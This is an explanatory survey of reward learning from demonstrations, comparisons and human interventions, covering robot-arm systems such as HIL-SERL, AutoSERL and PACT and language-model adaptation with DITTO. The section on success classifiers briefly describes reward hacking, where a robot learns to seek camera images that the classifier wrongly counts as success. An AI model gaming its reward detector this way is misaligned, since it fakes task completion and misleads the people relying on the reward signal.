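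Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, reduce this waste by sorting the features into three groups before the questions start. Their program uses the variation of each feature across the demonstrations to detect which ones the person neglected, and it uses a language model to identify irrelevant ones. It then edits the robot's beliefs for each group. Suppose the demonstrations suggest these weights, each with an uncertainty of 0.1:

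| Distance from | Weight from the demonstrations | Diagnosis | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.8 | Shown well | 0.8, uncertainty 0.1 |
| Person | −0.3 | Neglected | No opinion |
| Apple | 0.2 | Irrelevant | Close to 0 |

The robot's reward estimate no longer favors moving towards the person. This weight is now the most uncertain, so the information-gain rule chooses questions about it. The robot can also tell the user which feature's weight is uncertain and ask them to concentrate on that feature.

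Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks in which an arm carries a utensil or a cup of coffee. Each simulated user gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. The edited beliefs improved performance by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with DemPref's usual way of using demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the 20 set-ups. Each set-up had only five runs, so the averages better indicate what a new user could expect.

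The diagnosis can also be wrong. If the program marks a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards good information, and the robot starts out worse until the user's answers replace that information. Telling the user what to concentrate on also had mixed results. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance rose at first and then declined as the questions continued. The answers provided a lot of information about that feature but none about how to balance it against the others.

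In a study with 12 people, the edited beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward after 10 questions, and worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test the diagnosis. They also told participants what the robot should do, and measured success against that goal rather than the participants' own wishes.

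### Every kind of feedback as a noisy choice

DemPref uses similar formulas for demonstrations and comparisons because it treats both as choices that tend to favour a higher reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan generalised this idea in 2020 as reward-rational choice. A person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and each option stands for a trajectory $\psi(c)$. The probability of the choice is

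$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, apply the framework to four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the person chose | What they could have chosen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One trajectory | The other trajectory |
| Demonstration | The demonstrated behaviour | Any other possible behaviour |
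| Emergency stop | The robot halts and stays where it is | The robot carries on |
| Correction | The corrected trajectory | The robot's original trajectory |

Suppose a robot is about to knock over a glass. If continuing has a reward of −3 and stopping has a reward of 0, the person presses the stop button with probability $e^0/(e^0 + e^{-3}) = 0.95$. Not pressing the button is also a choice, so the robot can learn from that too.

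Because all the probabilities depend on the same reward function, a program can multiply them and fit the reward to all the feedback at once. The sum in the denominator has only two terms for a comparison, but a demonstration requires one term for every possible behaviour, which makes the sum hard to compute. In an Atari game with 18 joystick actions, a clip of 25 steps has $18^{25}$ possible action sequences, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$. The program would also need the screen images that each sequence would produce.

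Each way around this has a drawback. DemPref leaves out the denominator, which makes it sensitive to where each scale starts. Larian and colleagues break a demonstration into separate steps, so the person chooses only among the actions available at each step. This requires the Q-value of every action, and the program must recalculate these values whenever it tries a different reward.

Larian and colleagues also compared how much the four kinds of feedback narrow down the reward in a small grid world with two features. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest possible rewards, because each one shows that the chosen behaviour beats many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, because they can show which of two bad trajectories is worse as well as which behaviour is best. This fits DemPref's use of one demonstration followed by many comparisons,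 although the calculation assumes a teacher who never makes a mistake.

They also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment may leave the reward uncertain. This applies to the arm that stopped reaching for its target when the box moved. If the box is always far away during training, the data may not show how much progress a person would give up for extra clearance. In their simulations, choosing informative environments led to rewards that worked almost perfectly in new layouts, while random teaching with the same amount of feedback did worse. However, their program needed the true reward to choose the examples.

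### LEOPARD: ranking only what the agent and teacher have done

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* avoids the enormous denominator by treating a demonstration as a choice among trajectories that already exist. Its method, LEOPARD, assumes that a demonstration is better than everything the agent has done. For each trajectory $\tau_i$ that ranks above others, the probability is

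$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

where the sum covers only the observed trajectories that rank below $\tau_i$. For example, if a demonstration has a reward of 2, two agent attempts have rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1, then

$$P = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} \approx 0.67$$

Training minimises the sum of $-\ln P_i$ over all rankings. When only one trajectory ranks below $\tau_i$, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so the same formula handles comparisons.

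The reward function can also be fitted to rankings among demonstrations, with the best one ranked above the others and the agent's attempts. A teacher can also supply a negative demonstration, which shows what not to do and ranks below everything else. If we add one with a reward of −1 to the example, the good demonstration's probability falls slightly to 0.64 because there is one more alternative. The agent's two attempts should now rank above the negative demonstration, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. They remain unranked relative to each other until somebody compares them.

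The loss in the first example is $-\ln 0.67$, or about 0.41. If the total loss is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the learned reward puts every ranked pair in the right order. A pair in the wrong order would give the better trajectory a probability of at most one half, which would add at least $\ln 2$ to the loss.

Some simpler formulas lack this guarantee. Suppose the model only has to make it likely that a person would pick one of the demonstrations, no matter which. If it gives two demonstrations rewards of 4 and −2 and an agent attempt a reward of 0, that probability is

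$$\frac{e^4 + e^{-2}}{e^4 + e^{-2} + e^0} \approx 0.98$$

The loss is almost zero even though the model rates the second demonstration below the agent's own behaviour. If the agent has to behave like that demonstration before it can reach something better, the model will discourage it. In LEOPARD's loss, the second demonstration has a probability of only 0.12, which adds about 2.1 to the loss and forces training to correct the low rating.

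LEOPARD alternates between collecting the agent's behaviour, fitting a neural-network reward to all the feedback so far, and training the agent on that reward. The demonstrations therefore shape the reward throughout training. A penalty on sudden jumps in reward from one step to the next makes it easier for the agent to learn. Like DIP-RL, LEOPARD produces false labels once the agent catches up with the demonstrator.

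### Four simulated tasks

The LEOPARD experiments used two simulated walking robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), a spacecraft landing task (Lunar Lander), and Cliff Walking, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Programs generated all the feedback. For each comparison, they chose the preferred clip at random, with a higher probability for the clip with the higher true reward. The positive demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and the negative ones from agents trained on that reward with its sign reversed. Each setting had 16 runs.

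LEOPARD's developers compared it with two other methods that use demonstrations and comparisons. One fits a neural reward to the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning (DeepIRL) and then adjusts it using comparisons. The other, adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), adds comparisons to a discriminator that separates the expert from the agent. These are the average final rewards, with the best training setting for each rival method on each task:

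| Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| DeepIRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |

The gaps are large, but the set-up favoured LEOPARD in some ways. The team based the amount of feedback on how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. LEOPARD also received rankings of the demonstrations, which the other two methods can't use. The team's version of AILP left out the original's exploratory start and rule for choosing questions.

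With demonstrations alone, DeepIRL scored 849 on Cliff Walking and LEOPARD scored 580. The uncertainty is large enough that the difference could be due to chance. But LEOPARD's average leaves out three of its 16 runs, which the team treated as outliers because the agent fell off the cliff so often, while DeepIRL had no such runs.

The team then gave LEOPARD different kinds of feedback. When it combined several kinds, it reduced the amount of each, for example to half the demonstrations and half the comparisons:

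| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and positive demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Positive demonstrations alone worked best in Lunar Lander and Ant, while adding comparisons worked best in Half Cheetah. For Cliff Walking, the paper's text describes the mixture of all three as the best, but in its table of final scores, positive and negative demonstrations scored 883 and the mixture scored 514.

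Most of the differences between the best-performing methods are small compared with the variation between runs. In Half Cheetah, the standard errors are 386 for demonstrations plus comparisons and 555 for demonstrations alone, so the gap of 630 between them could easily be due to chance. Demonstrations plus comparisons did consistently well, but the results don't show that they are better than demonstrations alone.

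Comparisons fail much more clearly in Cliff Walking. An attempt lasts 250 steps, and the agent loses 1 point for each step it isn't at the goal, so an agent that neither falls nor reaches the goal scores −250. Agents trained on comparisons averaged −252. They had apparently learned to avoid the cliff but not to reach the goal, even though the simulated teacher favoured clips that were closer to the goal. Adding positive demonstrations raised the average to 670.

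Negative demonstrations seem to have helped only in Cliff Walking, where there is one obvious failure to avoid. In Half Cheetah and Ant, replacing some of the positive demonstrations with negative ones made the results much worse. A negative demonstration in these tasks shows only one of many ways to walk badly, which gives little information about how to walk well.

### Hand-picked features and simulated teachers

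A reward that is linear in its features can express only what those features allow. If one feature is speed, a linear reward can favour driving faster or slower, but it can't favour 30 miles an hour unless someone adds a feature such as how far the speed is from 30. Similarly, a weight on the distance to a laptop can't express that the distance matters only when the cup is full. More demonstrations or questions can't make up for a missing feature. The people who trained the Fetch arm worked with three features that the researchers had already chosen to suit the task.

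The small number of weights also lets DemPref keep track of every plausible reward and calculate which question would be most informative. A neural network can have millions of weights, which makes this much harder. Bıyık and colleagues have developed a way to choose comparisons for more flexible rewards, but they expect that adding demonstrations to it would be difficult. LEOPARD learns a neural-network reward from both demonstrations and comparisons, but it picks the clips to compare at random, favoring recent ones.

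The simulated teachers in DemPref and LEOPARD also demonstrated and judged by the same reward, apart from random errors and the closeness bonus in Cliff Walking. Real people may use different standards for the two. Bıyık and colleagues cite a driving study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more cautiously than they drove themselves. If someone demonstrates at 70 miles an hour but prefers clips at 60, fitting one reward function to both will produce a compromise that depends on how reliable the program assumes each kind of feedback to be.

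## Robot arms trained on hardware with 20 demonstrations or one

Training a physical robot for 50 million steps, as Ibarz and colleagues did with their Atari agents, is impractical. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to insert a circuit board, route a cable and move an object between bins. Each policy took 25 to 50 minutes to train on average and succeeded almost every time. A follow-up system, HIL-SERL, learns harder tasks with a person correcting the robot during training. In 2026, another team's AutoSERL replaced those corrections with rules built from a single demonstration.

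### Making the most of each step

SERL uses RLPD, a version of soft actor-critic that Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023. RLPD keeps the demonstrations and the robot's own experience in separate buffers and draws half of every training batch from each. If there are 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each and an hour of practice has produced 36,000 steps, a batch of 256 steps will include 128 from demonstrations, compared with about 13 if the program sampled uniformly from all the data.

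Unlike DQfD, RLPD has no extra loss that encourages copying the demonstrator, so a SERL robot can abandon the demonstrated actions as soon as it finds better ones. RLPD also updates its networks several times for each step the robot takes, because robot time is much scarcer than computing.

In Basiri Azad and Boedecker's simulated tasks, drawing half of each batch from demonstrations helped little by itself. Luo and colleagues argue that implementation details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm, and some of the details in their system have little to do with learning. For example, the policy only sets targets for the arm, and a much faster controller moves the motors. A controller that is too stiff can bend the fragile pins of a circuit board, while one that is too soft makes it hard to move the board into place quickly. A good controller also keeps the arm safe while the untrained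 policy tries random actions.

The robot's task also has to be reset after every attempt, whereas an Atari emulator resets instantly. For the task with two bins, SERL trains a second policy to put the object back, so training can continue without a person resetting it.

### A detector in place of a formula

All of these tasks have a sparse reward for success, so the robot needs a way to detect success. For the circuit board, a program can do this from the arm's position, because the gripper holds the board rigidly. Most other tasks require a camera, and the researchers train a classifier to distinguish examples of success from examples of failure. In HIL-SERL, the robot gets a reward when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.

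Even rare errors add up when the classifier checks every step. Suppose that it mistakes one unsuccessful image in a thousand for a success, at random, and that a failed attempt lasts 300 steps. The chance that the robot gets an undeserved reward is then

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

The robot can also learn to seek out images that the classifier mistakes for success, which is a form of reward hacking. To counter this, SERL includes VICE, which adds every state the robot visits to the examples of failure and retrains the classifier, so that it learns to reject these images as the robot finds them. But like the automatic labels in DIP-RL, some of these labels are false once the robot starts to succeed, because VICE labels successful states as failures too.

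### A person who takes over

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added human interventions to SERL. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A person then watches the robot practise, takes control with a hand-held 3D mouse when the robot gets into trouble, and gives control back. The person's actions become training data. In AutoSERL and E2HiL, two later systems built on the same design, these actions go into both buffers, so the robot keeps learning from them as often as from the demonstrations.

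As in DAgger, the person's corrections cover states the robot reaches through its own mistakes. But here the robot also learns from rewards, so a clumsy correction can still be useful. It brings the robot back to a state from which it can succeed, and the robot can later find a better way to reach that state.

*Science Robotics* published the work in 2025. The tasks include whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, flipping an object in a pan, passing objects between two arms, and assembling a computer motherboard, an IKEA shelf, a car dashboard and a timing belt. The robots reached near-perfect success on almost all of them after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. They succeeded about twice as often on average as policies trained by imitation on the same number of demonstrations and corrections, and they finished the tasks 1.8 times as fast.

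The arm starts each attempt from a random position within a set area, and the policy receives the arm's position relative to that start. Moving the start changes the policy's inputs in much the same way as moving the target, so the policy can still succeed if somebody moves the object.

A person has to watch throughout training but controls the robot for only part of it, sometimes a small part. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to install windows with 2 mm of clearance on each side. It reached 100% success after three hours of training, including 12 to 15 minutes of human control. With physical robots, people have often needed to intervene much more.

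### Rules built from one recording

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that people intervene in HIL-SERL when the robot hovers around one spot, moves away from the target because its Q-values are wrong, heads for an obstacle, or gets stuck against the object it is trying to use. Their system, AutoSERL, handles these cases automatically.

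Before training, a researcher records one demonstration and marks two points on it. At the first, the arm is in a safe position to try again, and at the second, the object it is holding is in stable contact with the target. Suppose the demonstration has 100 points and the marked ones are numbers 60 and 80. The program then guides the robot with a window 20 points long, which moves forward one point at every step. At step 50, the window covers points 30 to 50.

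If the arm is still near point 20, the closest point in the window is number 30. If that point is more than 2 cm away and ahead of the arm, the program steers the arm to within 5 mm of it. If the arm has already reached point 70, the closest point is number 50, which is behind it, so the program does nothing. The program therefore helps an arm that is slow or off course without holding back one that moves faster than the demonstrator.

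A separate rule deals with jams. If the arm is between the two marked points and moves less than 5 mm along the demonstration in 20 steps, the program treats it as stuck, moves it back to point 60 and replays the recorded movements up to point 80. This resembles Salimans and Chen's backward starts in Atari. Moving the arm back takes the place of restoring a saved game, as long as the arm is still holding the object.

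Finally, the program switches off all guidance for good once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions in an attempt.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks with two kinds of arm. SERL and HIL-SERL each had 20 demonstrations. Cloning had 20 for the insertion tasks, 10 for the hanging tasks and one for the drawer. The successes are out of 50 attempts without any guidance:

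| Task | AutoSERL: training time | AutoSERL: successes | SERL: successes after the same time | HIL-SERL: time to reach 50 of 50 | Cloning: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 50 | 20 | 6 min | 5 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 50 | 0 | 8 min | 2 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 50 | 0 | 48 min | 37 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 50 | 6 | 60 min | 38 |
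| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 50 | 0 | 70 min | 0 |
| Open a drawer with a hook | 45 min | 50 | 0 | 45 min | 35 |

AutoSERL took no longer than HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. It needed 154 minutes of training across all six, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL. Fifty successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, since a policy that succeeds 94% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of achieving this. The comparison with SERL shows only that SERL was slower, because each test stopped when AutoSERL was ready and SERL might have succeeded with more time.

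The robot also learned to do better than its recorded demonstration, completing the power plug task in 54 steps compared with the demonstration's 99.

### Limits of a single demonstration

In the main comparison, every attempt started from the same position, which makes the tasks easier than they sound. A policy cloned from one demonstration, with no further practice, opened the drawer in 35 of 50 attempts. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues moved the power plug's starting position by up to 3 cm in each direction, and AutoSERL still learned faster and more reliably than SERL. They don't report this test for the other five tasks.

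AutoSERL still needs people for more than the demonstration. Someone has to choose the two marked points by replaying the recording on the robot, and also mark whether each attempt succeeded, because the experiments used manual labels instead of a classifier. In the power plug task, making either the 5 mm or the 2 cm distance much larger or smaller also worsened performance.

The jam rule can only repeat what worked in the recording, so returning the arm to point 60 wouldn't help if the robot had dropped the plug. In all six tasks, the robot already holds an object and has to bring it to a single target, so there are few ways to fail. With the moving window but no jam rule, AutoSERL did worse than SERL because the window could guide the robot to places where it got stuck.

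The stopping rule mattered too. In the drawer task, when guidance continued throughout training, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot came to rely on the corrections. The program also misclassified small, careful movements as jams and interrupted them. Stopping too early was harmful too, as a limit of 50 interventions worked less well than a limit of ten.

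The discount factor of 0.97 in these experiments helps to explain the reliance. If the robot drifts off course and the program takes ten extra steps to bring it back, the value of the final success falls by only $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. Without guidance, the robot could lose the whole reward. Training therefore does little to discourage drift when the program always corrects it.

For the test with varying starting positions, however, the team left the guidance on throughout training, because the number of interventions then depends partly on where the attempt starts. The robot still learned the task, so leaving the guidance on isn't always harmful, but varied starts may require a different stopping rule.

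### What an intervention says about the robot's own action

HIL-SERL uses a human intervention as more experience to learn from, but an intervention also shows that the person preferred their own action to the one the robot was about to take. DemPref collects demonstrations and comparisons separately, while an intervention provides both at once without asking the person an extra question.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store the person's action $a_h$ together with the robot's rejected action $a_r$. The robot trains on the task reward as usual, with an additional loss for its current action $a$:

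$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_h \rVert - \lVert a - a_r \rVert\big)$$

Suppose the robot was about to move 1 cm to the left and the person moved it 1 cm to the right instead. With $\beta = 1$, standing still has a loss of $1 - 1 = 0$, moving 1 cm to the right has a loss of $0 - 2 = -2$, and moving 2 cm to the right also has a loss of $1 - 3 = -2$. Along this line, the loss is lower in the person's direction but is the same for any movement of at least 1 cm that way, whereas cloning would penalise the longer movement.

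The weight $\beta(s)$ depends on the situation $s$. Where people have intervened, a small network learns to predict

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_h - Q_a)}}$$

where $Q_h$ and $Q_a$ are the Q-values of the person's action and the robot's current one. If they are 0.8 and 0.3, the weight is 0.62. Once the robot's action has improved to 0.9, the weight falls to 0.48. In the robot's own experience, where nobody intervened, training pushes the weight towards 0.

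The team tested this on three tasks: pressing a bell, pushing a ball and moving a sandbag. The robot has to press the bell from above, because a sideways movement can tip it over. A robot trained without the extra loss tended to rush to the bell and often slid sideways near it. The success detector didn't penalise this, but the person's interventions did, so the robot learned something from them that wasn't in the reward.

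OHP-RL succeeded in 100%, 70% and 68% of attempts, while HIL-SERL managed 98%, 36% and 16%. On the sandbag, OHP-RL's 68% barely beat the 66% of SiLRI, a method that partly imitates the interventions. If each method had 50 attempts, as the percentages suggest, the gap is a single success. The gap widened when the helper only moved the robot away from danger instead of towards the goal, with OHP-RL falling to 52% and SiLRI to 30%. OHP-RL still needed the task reward. Without reinforcement learning, it succeeded only 34% of the time on the bell.

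### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

An intervention can also make the robot overestimate the value of a wrong move. Suppose the robot makes a wrong move and a person then needs 40 steps to rescue it and complete the task. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the recorded return from the wrong move is $0.98^{40}$, or about 0.45. Without the person, the attempt would probably have failed, with a return of 0.

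In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove this undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, first trains a progress model on the 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Each step's training label is the share of the demonstration that has passed, so a step halfway through gets 0.5. If estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before an intervention, PACT treats that stretch as a mistake.

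PACT then compares the Q-values of the person's action and the robot's at the moment of the intervention. If the robot's value is higher, the estimates contradict the person's judgement, so PACT lowers the training targets of the steps in the mistaken stretch. It lowers them less for earlier steps, which are less likely to have caused the problem. For example, if the robot's action has a Q-value of 0.50 and the person's has 0.42, the target for the last step falls by the full difference of 0.08, while the target for a step halfway through falls by $0.08 \times e^{-1.5}$, or 0.018. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

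On five tasks with a physical arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The gain was largest on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. On average, people controlled the robot for 32.3% of steps, down from 47.1%, and training took 63 minutes instead of 81. Multiplying each task's intervention rate by its training time gives about 24 minutes of human control per task with PACT and 40 with HIL-SERL.

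The correction doesn't bring the Q-values closer to the returns the robot actually received. In the mistaken stretches, HIL-SERL's estimates were 0.02 to 0.11 above those returns, while PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below them. But the returns include the person's rescue, so an estimate of what the robot could achieve alone should be lower, though the experiment can't show by how much. The progress model also assumes that a good attempt moves steadily forward, which may not hold for tasks with repeated movements.

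*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guards against the opposite error, in which the robot's value estimates for human actions are too low. It learns separate Q-values from successful human behaviour and penalises the robot's main estimates only when they fall below these. It also limits the robot to actions similar to those people took in the same situation, from which the robot can choose the one with the highest value.

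In a test with two cables, adding a penalty for differing from the learned human action, even within that range, cut the success rate after 70 minutes from 90% to 45%, though each version was run only once. The limit didn't help in a gear-assembly task, where the robot succeeded in 100% of attempts without it and 95% with it.

### Choosing which steps to learn from

People's corrections can also narrow the robot's range of actions too quickly. In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how each training step changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. A policy that picks between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If a few corrections push the probabilities to 99% and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits and the robot almost stops trying the second action, even if that action would sometimes be better.

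E2HiL estimates the effect of a step from the covariance

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\ \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $A$ is how much better that action is than the policy's average, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Entropy falls when actions that are already likely also look much better than average. The method ranks the steps in each batch by the size of this effect and leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 10% when it updates the policy. In a batch of 256, that removes about 38 steps. The Q-values still learn from all of them.

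Most of the steps the method leaves out come from human interventions. On average, an intervention step had an estimated effect about 50 times as large as one of the robot's own steps. Only a small part of the human help was either redundant or so influential that it cut exploration short. In one test, a cube could be in either of two places. The robot learned to reach the first after about 10,000 steps, kept exploring, and learned to reach the second by about 33,000. HIL-SERL learned more slowly and needed more help.

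Deng and colleagues also tested six household tasks, such as toasting bread, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Adding the selection rule to HIL-SERL raised its average success rate from 66.7% to 84.2% and lowered the share of human-controlled steps from 59.4% to 50.0%. The abstract reports a larger gain of 24.9% in success, but this seems to average gains in percentage points with a relative gain of 45% from tests on another robot. Leaving out the same number of steps at random didn't give a comparable improvement, so the choice of steps matters.

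### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

All five of these 2026 studies compare their method with HIL-SERL, and its results vary widely:

| New method | Tasks | HIL-SERL's success rate | New method's success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSERL | 6 | 100%, after 6 to 70 minutes | 100%, after 8 to 45 minutes | Liu and colleagues |
| E2HiL, added to HIL-SERL | 6 | 55% to 85% | 75% to 90% | Deng and colleagues |
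| PACT | 5 | 10% to 85% | 62.5% to 95% | Liu and colleagues |
| OHP-RL | 3 | 16% to 98% | 68% to 100% | Mo and colleagues |
| ReF-HIL | 5 | 0% to 16.7% | 91.7% to 100% | Luo and colleagues |

The HIL-SERL paper reported near-perfect success on tasks that look at least as hard. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. In the AutoSERL experiments, HIL-SERL took eight minutes to learn to insert a power plug that the robot was already holding, always starting from the same place. In the ReF-HIL experiments, where the robot started from random positions and had to pick the plug up from a table, HIL-SERL never succeeded.

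Training time may also matter. ReF-HIL reached a 90% success rate within 63 minutes on every task, while HIL-SERL's original tasks took up to two and a half hours. A team also usually knows how to get the best out of a method it has just developed, and may know the older method less well. The gains within each study are therefore more informative than the differences between studies, and even those gains may shrink when other people repeat the tests. The number of demonstrations is also a poor guide to whether a robot will learn a new task. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations in the AutoSERL, PACT and ReF-HIL experiments, but its results differed greatly between them.

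### Starting from a policy that already works sometimes

HIL-SERL trains its policies from scratch, although it uses an image network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects. A policy that can already do the task occasionally removes much of the exploration problem. If it succeeds in 14% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.86^{10} \approx 0.78$$

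so the robot will soon have a reward to learn from, even with no demonstrations in its buffer.

*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) freezes a policy trained by imitation and uses reinforcement learning to train a second one, which adds a small correction to each action. On a physical robot, 15 to 76 minutes of practice raised the success rate from 14–23% to about 64%.

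Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, apply the same idea to a robot with wheels and an arm. If the wheels stop slightly too far to one side, the arm misses its target. The program therefore chooses the correction for the wheels first and takes it into account when correcting the arm. It also learns from interventions, which make up at most 20% of the data, by minimising

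$$\log\big(1 + e^{Q_r - Q_h}\big)$$

where $Q_h$ is the value of the person's correction and $Q_r$ the value of the robot's. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with Q-values in place of total rewards. With 25 to 40 minutes of training per task, average success on three tasks rose from 39.2% to 75.0%. A single correction for the whole robot reached only 42.5%, and imitating the interventions lowered success to 6.7%.

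These base policies also learned by imitation, so they still needed demonstrations, but at an earlier stage. A large general model could make more of a difference. Vision-language-action models produce robot actions from camera images and a written instruction, and are usually trained on recordings of many tasks. ConRFT, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, adapts such a model to a new task. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from recorded data through cloning and an offline form of Q-learning, then practises on the robot with human interventions.

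Even with pretraining, the robots benefited from better use of human help. When Deng and colleagues added their selection rule to ConRFT, average success on two tasks, inserting a block and picking up a banana, rose by a further 6.6 percentage points, and the share of human-controlled steps fell by 7.5 points.

None of these results shows how many task demonstrations a pretrained model saves. To measure this, researchers would have to train robots on the same tasks with, for example, 0, 1, 5 and 20 demonstrations, both with and without the model. On the simplest tasks, a pretrained model may save at most one demonstration, since AutoSERL needed only one without a pretrained robot policy. Pretraining could help more when the robot has to find and pick up objects, or can fail in many different ways, because a single demonstration covers little of what can happen.

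## Language models taught from a handful of examples

A large language model can write emails, solve equations and fix simple bugs before it sees any examples of a new task. A handful of examples therefore teaches it little and mostly selects from what it can already do, such as writing formally or casually.

When training language models, the reward can be undefined or sparse. Nobody can write a formula for whether an email sounds like a particular person, so the reward for open-ended writing is undefined. A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on a bug fix, but on hard problems the model almost never passes, so the reward is sparse. In both cases, the policy is the model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A demonstration is an expert's written response to a prompt.

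### Turning seven texts into thousands of comparisons

DITTO, a method from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, adapts a language model to one person's writing using fewer than ten samples. The model first trains briefly to predict the person's texts. This step is supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behavioural cloning. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the program labels each answer as worse than the person's text. The model trains on these comparisons and writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

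DIP-RL used the same kind of automatic label in Minecraft. DITTO adds the assumption that each version of the model writes better than the one before, which gives a complete ranking:

$$\text{person} \succ \text{version } t \succ \text{version } t-1 \succ \dots \succ \text{version } 0$$

In each training batch, 70% of the comparisons are between the person's examples and outputs from the latest version of the model, 20% are between the person's examples and outputs from an older version, and 10% are between outputs from two versions.

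Suppose a person provides seven texts, and the model writes ten answers to each prompt in each of four rounds. The program can make $7 \times 10 \times 4 = 280$ comparisons with the person's texts. The four versions of the model, one from each round, form six pairs, which give another $6 \times 7 \times 10 \times 10 = 4{,}200$ comparisons, but all 4,480 depend on the same seven texts.

DITTO has no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that reads a reward off the model's own probabilities:

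$$r(x,y) = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the current model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed earlier version, and $\alpha$ scales the reward. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to minimise the usual loss.

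For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the person's email by 10 and lowered that of the model's own attempt by 10, the rewards are 1 and −1. The formula then gives the person's email a probability of 0.88 of being preferred, up from 0.5 before training. A rise of 10 makes the whole email about 22,000 times as likely, but in an email of 300 tokens, each token becomes only about 3% more likely on average. A large change in preference can therefore come from small changes in the probabilities of many tokens.

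DITTO depends heavily on keeping its reference version fixed. It won 70.1% of its comparisons with other methods in one set of tests, but only 45.8% when the team updated the reference every round. Collecting all the model's answers at the start lowered the win rate to 57.3%, and leaving out comparisons with older versions lowered it to 63.6%. Comparing versions with each other added only two percentage points.

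In DIP-RL, automatic labels became false when the agent became as good as the demonstrator. This is less of a problem for DITTO because it trains a model to write like one person, and that person's own writing is always the best example of their style. But the model can still memorise the few texts it has, and results got worse after more than six rounds.

### How DITTO compared with prompting and cloning

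The team tested DITTO on 20 authors. Ten had written emails and blog posts, and ten had written news articles. It adapted Mistral 7B, a small open model, to seven texts by each author. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author's real writing. These are each method's average win rates against the others:

| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles |
|---|---|---|
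| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
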